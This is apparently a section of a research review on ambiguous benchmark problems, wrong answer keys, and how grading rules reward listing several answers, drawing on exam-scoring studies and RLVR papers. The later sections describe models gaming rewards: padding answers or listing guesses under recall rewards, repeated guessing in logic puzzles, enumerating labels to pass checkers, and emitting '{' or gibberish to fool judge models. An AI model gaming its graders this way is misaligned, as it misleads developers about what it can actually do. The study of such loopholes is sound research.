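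Larger figures usually cover several kinds of flaw. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, a category that includes ambiguous wording, wrong keys and faulty grading. Their own experiment used 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which are marked invalid in a corrected edition of the dataset. Such flaws can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after the corrections.

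Truong and colleagues use patterns in models' scores to look for flawed questions. On a sound question, models that do well on the whole test should also do better than the others. If they do worse, an expert reviews the question. Up to 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed. But an ambiguous question would look normal if the stronger models chose the reading that matches the answer key.

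Factual questions seem to have alternative answers much more often. *A$^2$Search* (2025) estimates that 7.0% of questions in the TriviaQA benchmark and 19.7% in MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, have valid answers besides the one in the key. The paper calls these figures coarse, as they come from an automatic check of answers that five models produced. They also include alternative answers whatever their origin, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 1% figures.

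Ambiguous mathematics problems are hard to count because the judge has to know the subject. *The Illusion of Robustness* rejects ordinary human annotators for this reason and uses a model instead, keeping its reasoning to a minimum so that it doesn't overthink the questions. That reduces false alarms, but it could also miss the ambiguity in the round-table problem, which looks routine until someone asks whether rotations count as the same arrangement.

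### What dataset builders remove

Most builders of training sets discard problems that might have several answers because they are awkward to mark. Albalak and colleagues began with 643,374 problems and finished with 251,122. Where their data had no separate answers, they kept a problem only if its solution contained exactly one boxed answer. They removed multi-part problems using a text search for numbering such as (1) and (2) and a language model that classified each question. This filter matched 87,984 problems. They refined the model's prompt until manual checks showed that it caught over 98% of multi-part questions.

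The problem about the sum and its limit still passed the filters, perhaps because it joins its parts with "and" instead of numbering them. More importantly, the filters meant to ensure a unique answer check for missing answers, multiple parts and proofs, but not for wording with two readings, so a problem with exactly one boxed answer in its key can still be ambiguous.

Albalak and colleagues also turned 47,010 multiple-choice questions into open ones. Removing the options can create ambiguity, because they sometimes show which reading the writer meant. For example, if the options for the round-table problem are 20, 24, 60 and 100, they fit only the reading in which rotations count as the same. A model checked that each rewritten question could stand alone, and the team kept only questions that at least one of two Llama models had solved. But an ambiguous question would still pass if a model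 happened to choose the intended reading.

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) screened questions about images, including mathematical diagrams, for ambiguity. They inspected about 50 examples from each candidate dataset, then had a Qwen model remove questions that were vague or had no single answer determined by the image. Except in captioning tasks, they also removed samples whose answer keys held several values. This filter avoids trouble with the checker but also discards sound problems such as x² = 4, so the trained model gets less practice at giving complete solution sets.

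Question filtering raised the average score on spatial tasks by 1.9 points but lowered the score on science and mathematics tasks from 45.4 to 43.6. Answer filtering left the science and mathematics score almost unchanged, at 45.5. Sarch and colleagues kept both filters because they judged that the largest gains outweighed the losses.

Researchers now also use much stronger models to audit problems. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to keep only well-posed problems with a valid answer key that agreed with the worked solution. This audit and the removal of duplicates cut one pool from 5,440 problems to 3,322. The paper doesn't report how many problems were removed for ambiguity, so the size of the cut doesn't show how common ambiguous problems were.

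### Filters that rely on a model's attempts

Many builders instead sample several solutions to each problem and compare the answers with the key. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) mentions answers with "multiple valid interpretations" as a source of misleading rewards, but none of its four filters tests for them. The filters remove proofs and problems in other languages, duplicates, problems of unsuitable difficulty, and problems with keys longer than 20 characters. Together they reduced about a million problems to 62,118. The length limit would exclude the most accurate key to the round-table problem, which would list the three answers with their conditions.

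Li and colleagues' difficulty filter can favour ambiguous problems. For most of the data, a model attempted each problem five times, and they dropped the problem if all five attempts passed or all five failed. This removes easy, clear problems but keeps an ambiguous one if the model's attempts follow different readings.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a filter for problems with wrong answer keys. A model attempted each problem sixteen times, and if a majority of attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the key, Mistral removed the problem. Format filters had already cut the pool from 699,000 problems to 501,000, and the difficulty stage, which included this test, left 38,000. The report doesn't give a separate count of the problems removed by the majority test.

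*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a far more lenient test on a bank of 1.78 million exam questions from an Indian education company. Cleaning, which included a model's check for incomplete questions, left 1.36 million. A model then solved each question once, and a judge model accepted the answer key if the solver's answer matched it. If not, the solver tried four more times and then sixteen more, and one match was enough. This left 1.25 million questions.

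The invented probabilities from the first section, 0.6 for 24, 0.3 for 120 and 0.1 for 12, show how these tests treat the round-table problem. The table gives the chance that the problem survives each test, assuming that the attempts are independent and that a majority means more than half:

| Test for keeping the problem | Key is 24 | Key is 120 | Key is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: five attempts include both a pass and a fail | 91% | 83% | 41% |
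| *Magistral*: no majority against the key in sixteen attempts | 97% | 28% | 26% |
| Rastogi and colleagues: at least one match in up to 21 attempts | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

All three tests usually keep an ambiguous problem when its key is the answer to the most common reading. Only Mistral's test usually removes the problem when the key is the answer to another reading. The ambiguous problems that survive Mistral's test would therefore mostly have the most common reading's answer, such as 24, as their key. Training on them rewards a model for adopting that reading without saying so. The builder would see no sign of a fault, because the models' answers would match the key.

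The calculation also applies to the hard problem, where 41, 43 and 47 have the same three probabilities. If the correct key is 43, Mistral's test discards this sound problem 72% of the time. Mistral reduced this risk by using a stronger model for the final round of attempts, since a weaker one would have thrown out many difficult problems. The lenient test is instead prone to accepting wrong keys. If a wrong key matches a mistake that the model makes one time in ten, the key has an 89% chance of passing.

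### Training on wrong keys

When the key to an ambiguous problem follows an unusual reading, it affects a model in training much as a wrong key does, because the usual answer earns no reward. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers among the supposedly wrong keys used in one of the earlier experiments that suggested wrong keys hardly matter. In that experiment, a model trained entirely on these keys came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct keys on MATH-500. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, that had failed to match the original keys, but eight in a random sample of 20 were actually correct.

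This happened either because the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form or because the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. To find such cases, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every correct answer to each problem. They compared these answers with the supposedly wrong keys, first using Math-Verify and then using GPT-5 as a judge. They also checked samples by hand and found no judging errors in the last 100.

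GPT-5 Pro identified 9.0% of the supposedly wrong original keys as incomplete. This isn't the rate of ambiguity in mathematics datasets, because the sample contains only problems on which a model had disagreed with the key. The prompt also asked for all "distinct and correct answers" without separating multiple solutions to one reading from answers to different readings. Zhu and Kang removed every key that might be right, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

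They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on these problems and on problems with correct keys. Compared with correct keys, wrong keys lowered accuracy by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME problems and 8.5% on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition. This was no better than rewarding any response that contained a box. Random numbers as keys did more damage and left the model worse than before training. Five modified versions of GRPO, some designed to cope with noise, didn't close the gap when half the keys were wrong.

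During training on wrong answer keys, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. The wrong keys repeated errors that the model already tended to make, so it could earn reward without learning anything new. Errors from other people or programs might be harder to reproduce and could have a different effect. The loss also depends on how many keys are wrong, and was only 1.5% when 10% of them were. If about 1% of problems are ambiguous, they probably do little harm to overall accuracy, though a model could still learn from them how to respond to ambiguity.

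Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in training data, using the task of turning questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a popular dataset for this task. Five larger models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. Ambiguous language contributes to errors in such data, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of plain mistakes.

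Under the GPT-5 judge's instructions, a student answering a question with several distinct correct answers "only needs to provide one of them". The example that follows accepts 11 when the key is 12 and −12, which seems to be a typo. The instructions don't mention responses that list several answers. Accepting any one correct answer made sense for cleaning the data, because the aim was to remove every supposedly wrong key that might be right, and an unnecessary removal lost only one problem. As a training reward, the same rule would give full credit to an incomplete solution set, but Zhu and Kang used Math-Verify for the reward instead of this judge.

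## How much does listing several answers pay under each grading rule?

Whether an extra answer is worth listing depends on the grading rule and on how likely that answer is to match the key. Suppose the answer key has one value, and the model's candidates match it with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃. Let S be the chance that a list of the k most likely candidates includes the key's value, which is the sum of the first k probabilities. The examples below use invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.5 for one answer, 0.8 for two and 1 for all three.

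### Expected marks when the key holds one value

Many rules give a fixed mark g(k) to a list of k answers that contains the key, and 0 to any other list. The expected mark is g(k) × S, where S is the probability that the list contains the key. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) studies such rules for classifiers, which are programs that sort images or texts into categories and may name several categories when unsure. Because g(k) is the same for every list of length k, the best list of that length contains the k most likely candidates. A model with ten candidates has to compare only ten lists, one for each length, instead of all 1,023 possible lists.

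The any-match rule has g(k) = 1 and pays S. Every added candidate with any chance of being right raises the expected mark.

If the mark is the precision of the list, g(k) = 1/k and the expected mark is S/k. This is the average of the k highest probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, p₁. A longer list can at best tie with a single answer, when all the listed candidates are equally likely.

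F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A list that contains the only value in the key has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/k, so

F1 = 2 × (1/k) × 1 / (1/k + 1) = 2/(k + 1),

and the expected mark is 2S/(k + 1). One answer earns p₁ and two earn 2(p₁ + p₂)/3, so the second answer pays if p₂ is more than half of p₁. More generally, one more answer pays if its probability exceeds S/(k + 1), where S and k describe the list so far. In the example, the second candidate clears its threshold (0.3 against 0.25) but the third doesn't (0.2 against 0.27). Mortier and colleagues proved that under F1, once the expected mark starts to fall, further answers only lower it. A model can therefore stop at the first answer that doesn't pay.

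A stricter rule gives 0 if the response contains any wrong answer. A single answer then scores p₁ on average, and a longer list scores 0 because at least one of its answers must be wrong.

Another option is to give 1 for the right answer and deduct c for each wrong one. An extra answer with probability p changes the expected mark by p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > c/(1 + c).

With a deduction of 0.5 the threshold is 1/3, so including the second candidate in the example slightly lowers the expected score. The threshold also applies to the first answer, so giving no answer is better if the model's best candidate falls below it. A deduction of 1 raises the threshold to 1/2, which no second candidate can exceed, but it also penalises a single honest answer to any problem the model solves less than half the time.

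Under the last-answer rule, the expected score is the probability of the last candidate. A model that lists its best guess last scores p₁ on average, however many others it mentions first. Under the commit rule, a response also scores p₁ on average if it commits to the likeliest candidate, and 0 if it never commits to one.

| Rule | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-match | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
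| Precision | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Any wrong answer voids the mark | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Deduction of 0.5 per wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Last-answer, likeliest candidate last | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last-answer, likeliest candidate first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Commit, settling on the likeliest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commit, without settling | – | 0 | 0 |

The gain under F1 may be too small to affect training much, though it grows as the candidates become closer to equally likely. In a large GRPO group where half the responses give one answer and half list all three, the lists' average advantage is 1.15 higher under the any-match rule. If the second half gives pairs instead and the group is graded by F1, the pairs' average advantage is only 0.08 higher. With three equally likely candidates, the average F1 score is 0.33 for one answer and 0.50 for all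 three.

### Should a correct list earn more than 1/k?

A rule of the form g(k) × S that gives full marks to a single correct answer can reward hedging when g(k) is greater than 1/k. Suppose the model has k candidates, each with probability 1/k. One answer scores 1/k on average, and the full list scores g(k). When g(k) is less than 1/k, hedging never raises the expected score, because S/k can't exceed p₁.

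Mortier and colleagues treat this as a reason to reject precision. In their example, ten categories each have a probability of 0.1 and the rest have a probability of zero. Precision gives the same expected mark, 0.1, to a single guess and to a list of all ten. They think the list is clearly the better prediction, since it would, for example, let a doctor investigate ten diseases instead of a hundred, so they require g(k) to be above 1/k. Someone training a model to commit to one answer wants the opposite, so for them it is useful that precision gives the list no advantage.

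*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) makes a similar case for giving a correct pair more credit. It compares two doctors under a rule equivalent to precision. One picks at random between two equally likely diseases, and the other always names both. Each has an expected mark of 1/2 per visit, although the second is more reliable. To reflect this difference, the paper gives a correct pair a mark between 0.65 and 0.8. With the example's probabilities, a pair would then earn between 0.52 and 0.64 on average, against 0.50 for one answer. F1 gives a correct pair 0.67, which is within the paper's range. A designer who chooses F1 as a compromise between precision and recall therefore also gives a bonus to a careful pair of guesses, perhaps without meaning to.

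The best-known method for set-valued prediction that doesn't use marks is conformal prediction, which builds a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. In the example, a target of 80% requires two answers and a target of 90% requires three. This suits a user who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't determine how much credit the list should earn. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) still describes the design of marks as a trade-off between covering the correct category and keeping the set small.

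### Identical marks for ambiguity and ignorance

Suppose the answers 24, 120 and 12 in the round-table problem have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and so do 41, 43 and 47 in the hard problem. Every row of the table above then applies to both problems, so the two lists have the same expected mark under each rule.

No cleverer formula can avoid this as long as the mark depends only on how the listed values match a single key. For any such rule,

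expected mark = Σ P(key = a) × mark(list, a), summed over all candidates a.

If 41, 43 and 47 replace 24, 120 and 12, every term stays the same.

A rule that forbids lists encourages a model to learn different things from hard and ambiguous problems. On a hard problem, better reasoning can raise the probability of the right answer towards 1, leaving little for a list to add. On an ambiguous problem, a model that already calculates correctly can raise its expected mark only by learning which conventions the answer keys' authors tend to follow.

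### When the key holds every valid answer

Suppose the answer key for the round-table problem is the set {24, 120, 12}. A response that gives k of these values and nothing else has precision 1 and recall k/3, so its F1 is 2k/(k + 3). The answer key for the hard problem still has one value, so the expected marks for that problem don't change.

| Rule | Round table: one, two or three answers | Hard problem: one, two or three answers |
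|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.80, 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.50, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.50 |
| Exact match with the whole set | 0, 0, 1.00 | 0.50, 0, 0 |

Recall still doesn't distinguish the problems, because it gives both full lists 1.00. Precision gives the lists different scores, but the model has no reason to mention a second reading when 24 alone already gets full marks. F1 does better, giving the full list 1.00 on the round-table problem and 0.50 on the hard problem, where the best list scores only 0.03 more than a single answer. Exact matching is the only rule in the table that scores the full list highest on the ambiguous problem and a single answer highest on the hard one. However, it gives zero to a response with two of the three readings, so it doesn't reward a model that is just beginning to recognize ambiguity.

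These figures assume that the key is known to be complete. In practice, the model would have to estimate how likely that is. Let q be the probability that the key to an ambiguous problem lists all three readings, and suppose that otherwise it lists only one, with the usual probabilities. Under exact matching, the full list scores q on average and the single answer 24 scores 0.5(1 − q), so the list is better only if q exceeds 1/3. Under F1, 24 alone scores 0.5 on average with either kind of key, while the full list scores 0.5 with an incomplete key and 1 with a complete one, so the list is better whenever q is above 0. Under precision, the single answer scores higher unless every key is complete.

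Exact matching therefore rewards the full list only when more than a third of the ambiguous problems have complete keys. Most dataset builders try to keep only problems with one stored answer, so q is probably close to 0 in many collections. Adding a few complete keys to these might not change what exact matching encourages.

### Partial knowledge in exams

Examiners have studied lists of candidate answers for decades. In *A Subset Selection Technique for Scoring Items on a Multiple Choice Test*, Gibbons, Olkin and Sobel (1979) let a student choose any set of options for a question with one correct answer, then scored the set by its size and whether it included that answer. They also considered questions with several correct answers, but fixed the number in advance. In the round-table problem, the model isn't told that there are three readings, because discovering this is part of the task.

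In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong, and the remaining options are in effect their list. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond, Bodger and colleagues, 2013) compared this format with ordinary single answers at Swansea University. Each question had five options. On the elimination sheet, a student gained 1 mark for each wrong option crossed out and lost 4 for crossing out the right one. On the single-answer sheet, a student gained 4 marks for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one.

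The two sheets turn out to follow the same deduction rule. If a student leaves k options standing, the elimination sheet pays 5 − k when the right answer is among them and −k when it isn't. With S as the chance that it is among them, the expected mark is

S(5 − k) − (1 − S)k = 5S − k.

Dividing by the maximum of 4 gives S − 0.25(k − S), which is the expected mark for listing k answers with a deduction of 0.25 for each wrong one. The break-even probability is 0.25/1.25, or 1/5. A student who is sure the answer is one of three equally likely options gets 0.50 by leaving all three uneliminated, but only 0.17 on average by choosing one. A student who leaves exactly one option uneliminated gets the same mark on both sheets, so the elimination format should never lower the expected mark of someone who judges the probabilities well.

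The results are consistent with this. Bond and colleagues had students answer the same 25 questions on both sheets. The average score rose from 44.0% to 48.3% for 136 first-year students, and from 34.6% to 38.0% for 40 second-year students. In a survey straight after the test, students tended to agree that elimination let them answer conservatively by "hedging my bets" and to disagree that single answers did. The test was voluntary, and many students admitted that they hadn't revised enough, so they had more partial knowledge to express than they might in a final exam.

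If a grading rule raises the average score, examiners may have to change the pass mark. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) tested a modified elimination rule in real exams taken by 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium (*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*). Compared with a rule that deducts marks for wrong single answers, students left fewer questions blank and appeared to guess less, and the average score did not rise. Under deductions, cautious students tend to leave questions blank even when a guess would have a positive expected mark, so the score partly measures their attitude to risk.

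Such concerns lead some examiners to avoid deductions. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, recommends 1 point for a correct response and 0 for a wrong or missing one, partly because some countries' legal systems may not accept negative marks.

The usual deduction also doesn't carry over well to mathematics problems without printed options. For a question with n options, examiners often deduct 1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer, which gives a blind guess an expected score of 0. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the formula would set the deduction at 1/999, and listing any candidate with a probability above 0.1% would raise the expected score. The deduction keeps random guesses from raising the expected score, but a hedge consists of answers that are much more likely than random ones.

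All these calculations also assume that the stated probabilities are accurate. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, calculated expected scores for six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions. In every case, a misinformed student had a lower expected score than one who knew nothing. A model that is sure of a wrong convention for circular arrangements could likewise lose marks by ruling out the reading that the answer key follows.

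### Telling models the rule

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested whether 31 current models adjust their answers to a scoring scheme when the prompt states how it awards points. The schemes were ordinary scoring and six alternatives borrowed from education. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects).

Elimination is the scheme closest to listing several answers. In one version, a model's score was the share of wrong options it eliminated, or 0 if it eliminated the right answer. A model could always match its ordinary score by eliminating everything except its preferred answer. Yet on ARC, 29 of the 31 models scored lower under elimination than under ordinary scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 98.1% to 90.4%. On SuperGPQA, where models have more doubt, 20 of the 31 scored higher, possibly because they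 left several options open. Some of the differences are small, and all come from single runs. Llama 3.1 70B's score of 14.2% on ARC under elimination may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, since it scored exactly 0 when asked for probabilities instead.

Another scheme deducted 1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer and let models abstain. On ARC, this changed the ranking of models no more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. The rank correlation with ordinary scoring was 0.94 for the deduction and 0.93 for the rewording, compared with 0.80 for elimination. GPT models rarely abstained, and Command R+ abstained most often.

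The GPT models had the better strategy for scoring points. The most likely of n options always has a probability of at least 1/n, the break-even point for this deduction, so choosing it never has a lower expected mark than abstaining. But the prompt also told models to abstain if they weren't confident, so Command R+ may have been following that instruction instead of maximising its score.

*Check The Scoreboard* also tried confidence-based marking, which lets a model express doubt by labelling its one answer low, medium or high confidence instead of adding a second answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected marks are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. Low confidence is therefore best when p is below 2/3, medium when it is between 2/3 and 4/5, and high when it is above 4/5. On SuperGPQA, many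 models that had mostly stated high confidence on the easier datasets moved to low or medium, so their stated confidence was at least somewhat sensitive to difficulty.

The experiment can't show how much of any change came from the points, because each scheme altered the task as well as the scoring. A model might eliminate several options simply because the prompt asked for a list of wrong ones. Much of the research on students has the same limitation. According to *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, most methods for measuring partial knowledge require changes to the instructions, the form of response and the scoring rule.

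Two other studies changed the stakes but not the form of response. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the trial. If the penalty is c, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least c/(1 + c), which is about 99% at the highest penalty. The ten models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, still answered almost everything.

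The models could often have scored higher by using their own confidence estimates. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more. Its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. Applying the break-even formula to its stated confidence would have raised the score to −0.09. Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

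*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that the effect of a prompt's wording can be mistaken for a response to the scoring rule. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeded t. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. After Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. That may be largely because the rate was already near its maximum, but abstention didn't rise with t in the original format either.

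Larger models may be somewhat more responsive to the threshold. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

These experiments give only indirect evidence about hedging, because none of them asked models to solve open mathematics problems under a stated rule for lists. A model that responds weakly to written rules may still respond strongly in training, where it can learn to list answers without being told the rule or calculating that a list raises its expected score.

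## What do models learn when a list of guesses can pass?

Any-match rules and recall-based scoring reward plausible extra answers, so an algorithm such as GRPO can make a model list answers more often once it happens to write some lists. Most reports of such behaviour come from question answering, and few include a count of the lists.

### A search agent under three rewards

*MaskSearch* describes an agent that answers questions by querying a search tool and reasoning about the results. In training, half of the reward depended on the response's format and half on its answer. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the answer, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

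The simplest of the three rewards was token-level recall, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. The model trained with it padded its answers, and did notably worse than the models trained with the other two rewards when a judge model marked the answers.

The second reward subtracted a penalty for length. If L is the length of the answer and K the length of the key,

answer reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(L / 8K), 0), 4).

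The penalty is zero for answers up to eight times as long as the key. Each further doubling of the length adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. Answers became much shorter, but the researchers observed that the model still exploited the reward by listing possible answers.

Under the formula, if the key is a two-word name, the model can list eight such names without penalty. Listing sixteen lowers the score by 0.2, so the other eight are worth including if they add more than 0.2 to the expected recall. A list of any length scores at least 0.2 if it contains the key, while a short answer that shares no words with the key scores zero.

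A smaller allowance wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose the penalty started as soon as the answer was longer than the key, and the model had three candidates of equal length with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct. Giving only the most likely one would earn 0.50 on average, giving the top two would earn 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and giving all three would earn 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68.

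The third reward came from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the answer with the key and scored it 0 or 1. This reward beat the other two by 34.71 and 19.48 points, and the researchers adopted it. If those figures follow the order in which the paper introduces the rewards, the length penalty closed about 15 points of the gap and left about 19.

Those 19 points don't measure the harm done by lists. The paper mentions enumeration but gives no rate, so leftover padding or weaker reasoning may account for part of the gap. The evaluation judge was also a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the evaluation favours the version trained to satisfy such a judge. Any list that passed the judge in training would probably pass again in the evaluation. The paper's main benchmark results can't reveal lists either, because they use token-level recall.

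### Longer answers that are not lists

*ZeroSearch* (2025) trains a model to use a search engine simulated by another language model. In preliminary experiments with exact match as the reward, the model tended to write very long answers, which the researchers interpreted as a way to increase the chance of including the right one. A strict exact-match test would fail such answers, so their test presumably passed any answer that contained the reference answer.

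They switched to an F1 score that counts words. When the listed names are equally long and share no words, this score equals F1 over whole answers, so listing two candidates of similar likelihood can still score slightly higher than a single guess.

Length alone is weak evidence of guessing, though. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained a small open model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The reward came from SanSi, a judge model that returns a probability for each option it receives instead of writing text. SmolLM2 wrote eight answers to each question, SanSi received the distinct ones as options, and each answer's reward was the probability SanSi gave it. The training used no answer keys.

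SanSi can run its input through the same layers up to eight times before it gives its probabilities. With rewards from eight passes, the share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%, and the average answer grew from 2.6 words to 3.6. With rewards from a single pass, accuracy hardly changed, but answers grew to 5.5 words. The extra length doesn't seem to come from guessing, because when Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the answers to 3,000 test questions, it labelled at most 0.7% of them as hedged under any of the rewards.

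Many of the extra words added harmless detail. After training with the eight-pass reward, 17.5% of answers contained the key plus extra words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates", and the grader accepted 95.6% of these as correct. The reward partly explains the extra words, because Gan and colleagues treated two answers as the same option if their word-level F1 was at least 0.8. Adding one word to a two-word answer gives an F1 of exactly 0.8, so both versions earned the same reward.

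The 0.7% covers only lists that contain the right answer, because the grader's instructions reserve the label "hedged" for those. A list of three wrong names counts as wrong. The reward also gave lists little advantage, because SanSi's probabilities add up to 1 across the options, and a response such as "Paris or Lyon" would have to share that total with "Paris" and "Lyon". Under the recall reward in *MaskSearch*, by contrast, a list always scored at least as high as any single name in it.

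### Few reports from mathematics

Few reports directly describe models giving several boxed answers or guessing repeatedly in RLVR on mathematics. One reason may be that common checkers such as Math-Verify select a single match, so putting guesses in separate boxes seldom increases the reward.

In the closest report, *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Under their early reward rules, they consistently saw the model exploit loopholes, including "Repeatedly guessing answers without proper reasoning." They give no rate and don't say whether the guesses appeared together in one response.

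Guessing can succeed here because a puzzle with n people has only 2ⁿ possible answers, or eight for the smallest training puzzles, which had three people. Xie and colleagues tightened the rules to require each tag exactly once and in the right order, which prevents a second answer block. A response gains 1 point for correct format and loses 1 for incorrect format. It then gains 2 for a correct answer, loses 1.5 for a wrong one, and loses 2 for a missing or unreadable one.

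These rules discourage repeated guesses but not a single guess. A blind guess at a three-person puzzle has an expected answer score of (2 − 7 × 1.5)/8 = −1.06, which is better than the −2 for giving no answer. The model still learned to solve the puzzles, and its accuracy with three people rose from 40% to 99%.

Other reports describe behaviour that only resembles hedging. In the pilot runs for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, the model answered a counting problem with a range from 0 to 10 and a relativity question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light", so each reply covered many values without naming a specific one.

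*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on 10,000 mathematical and 10,000 factual questions. Some responses contained several final summaries, all with the same correct answer, and earned a positive but reduced reward. The reduction discourages this repetition. If the summaries gave different answers, the reward would depend on which one the checker read.

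Models can also use enumeration to avoid finding a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to infer rules such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR instead listed a label for each train, and a checker that tested only the examples accepted the list. These labels aren't competing guesses, since they can all be true at once.

### How a model finds a loophole

A program can search for a checker's loopholes before any training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a deliberately faulty mathematics checker that accepted the first number anywhere in a response and ignored contradictory final answers. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search found, within two attempts, a wrong response that passed.

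Ray then repaired the checker in steps. When it required a marked final answer, the number of wrong responses that passed fell from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers caught no more of them, and a stricter comparison of numbers caught the remaining 28.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, which passed all ten responses that mentioned the right value in running text without marking it as the final answer. Whether that is an error depends on what the task requires. The study did not train a language model. Its search used prepared templates that already contained the exploits, whereas a model in training would have to produce such responses itself.

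Huang and colleagues observed this in training on mathematics problems. They used a small judge model that they had trained to mark answers, and compared its rewards with marks from GPT-4o. After about 450 iterations, the two diverged sharply. The model being trained was exploiting the judge, mostly with single symbols such as "{" or long strings of gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. This did not happen when they used the judge's base model without the extra training.

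Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such differences by a pattern's exposure:

exposure = how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Their runs had 256 responses per training step, so they multiply this product by 256 to get the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. If a model writes "{" in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it half the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56. A pattern the model never writes has an exposure of zero, however easily it would fool the judge.

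Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 14 patterns already known to fool judges. On its own, the model used any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. They therefore fine-tuned it on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and varied the shares between runs. Then they trained it with GRPO, using a judge model as the only source of reward.

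Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in only 6 runs, and the pattern's frequency alone identified it in 2. Exposure also fits the result from Huang and colleagues, whose trained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13%.

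All 12 cases of exploitation were in runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred in runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

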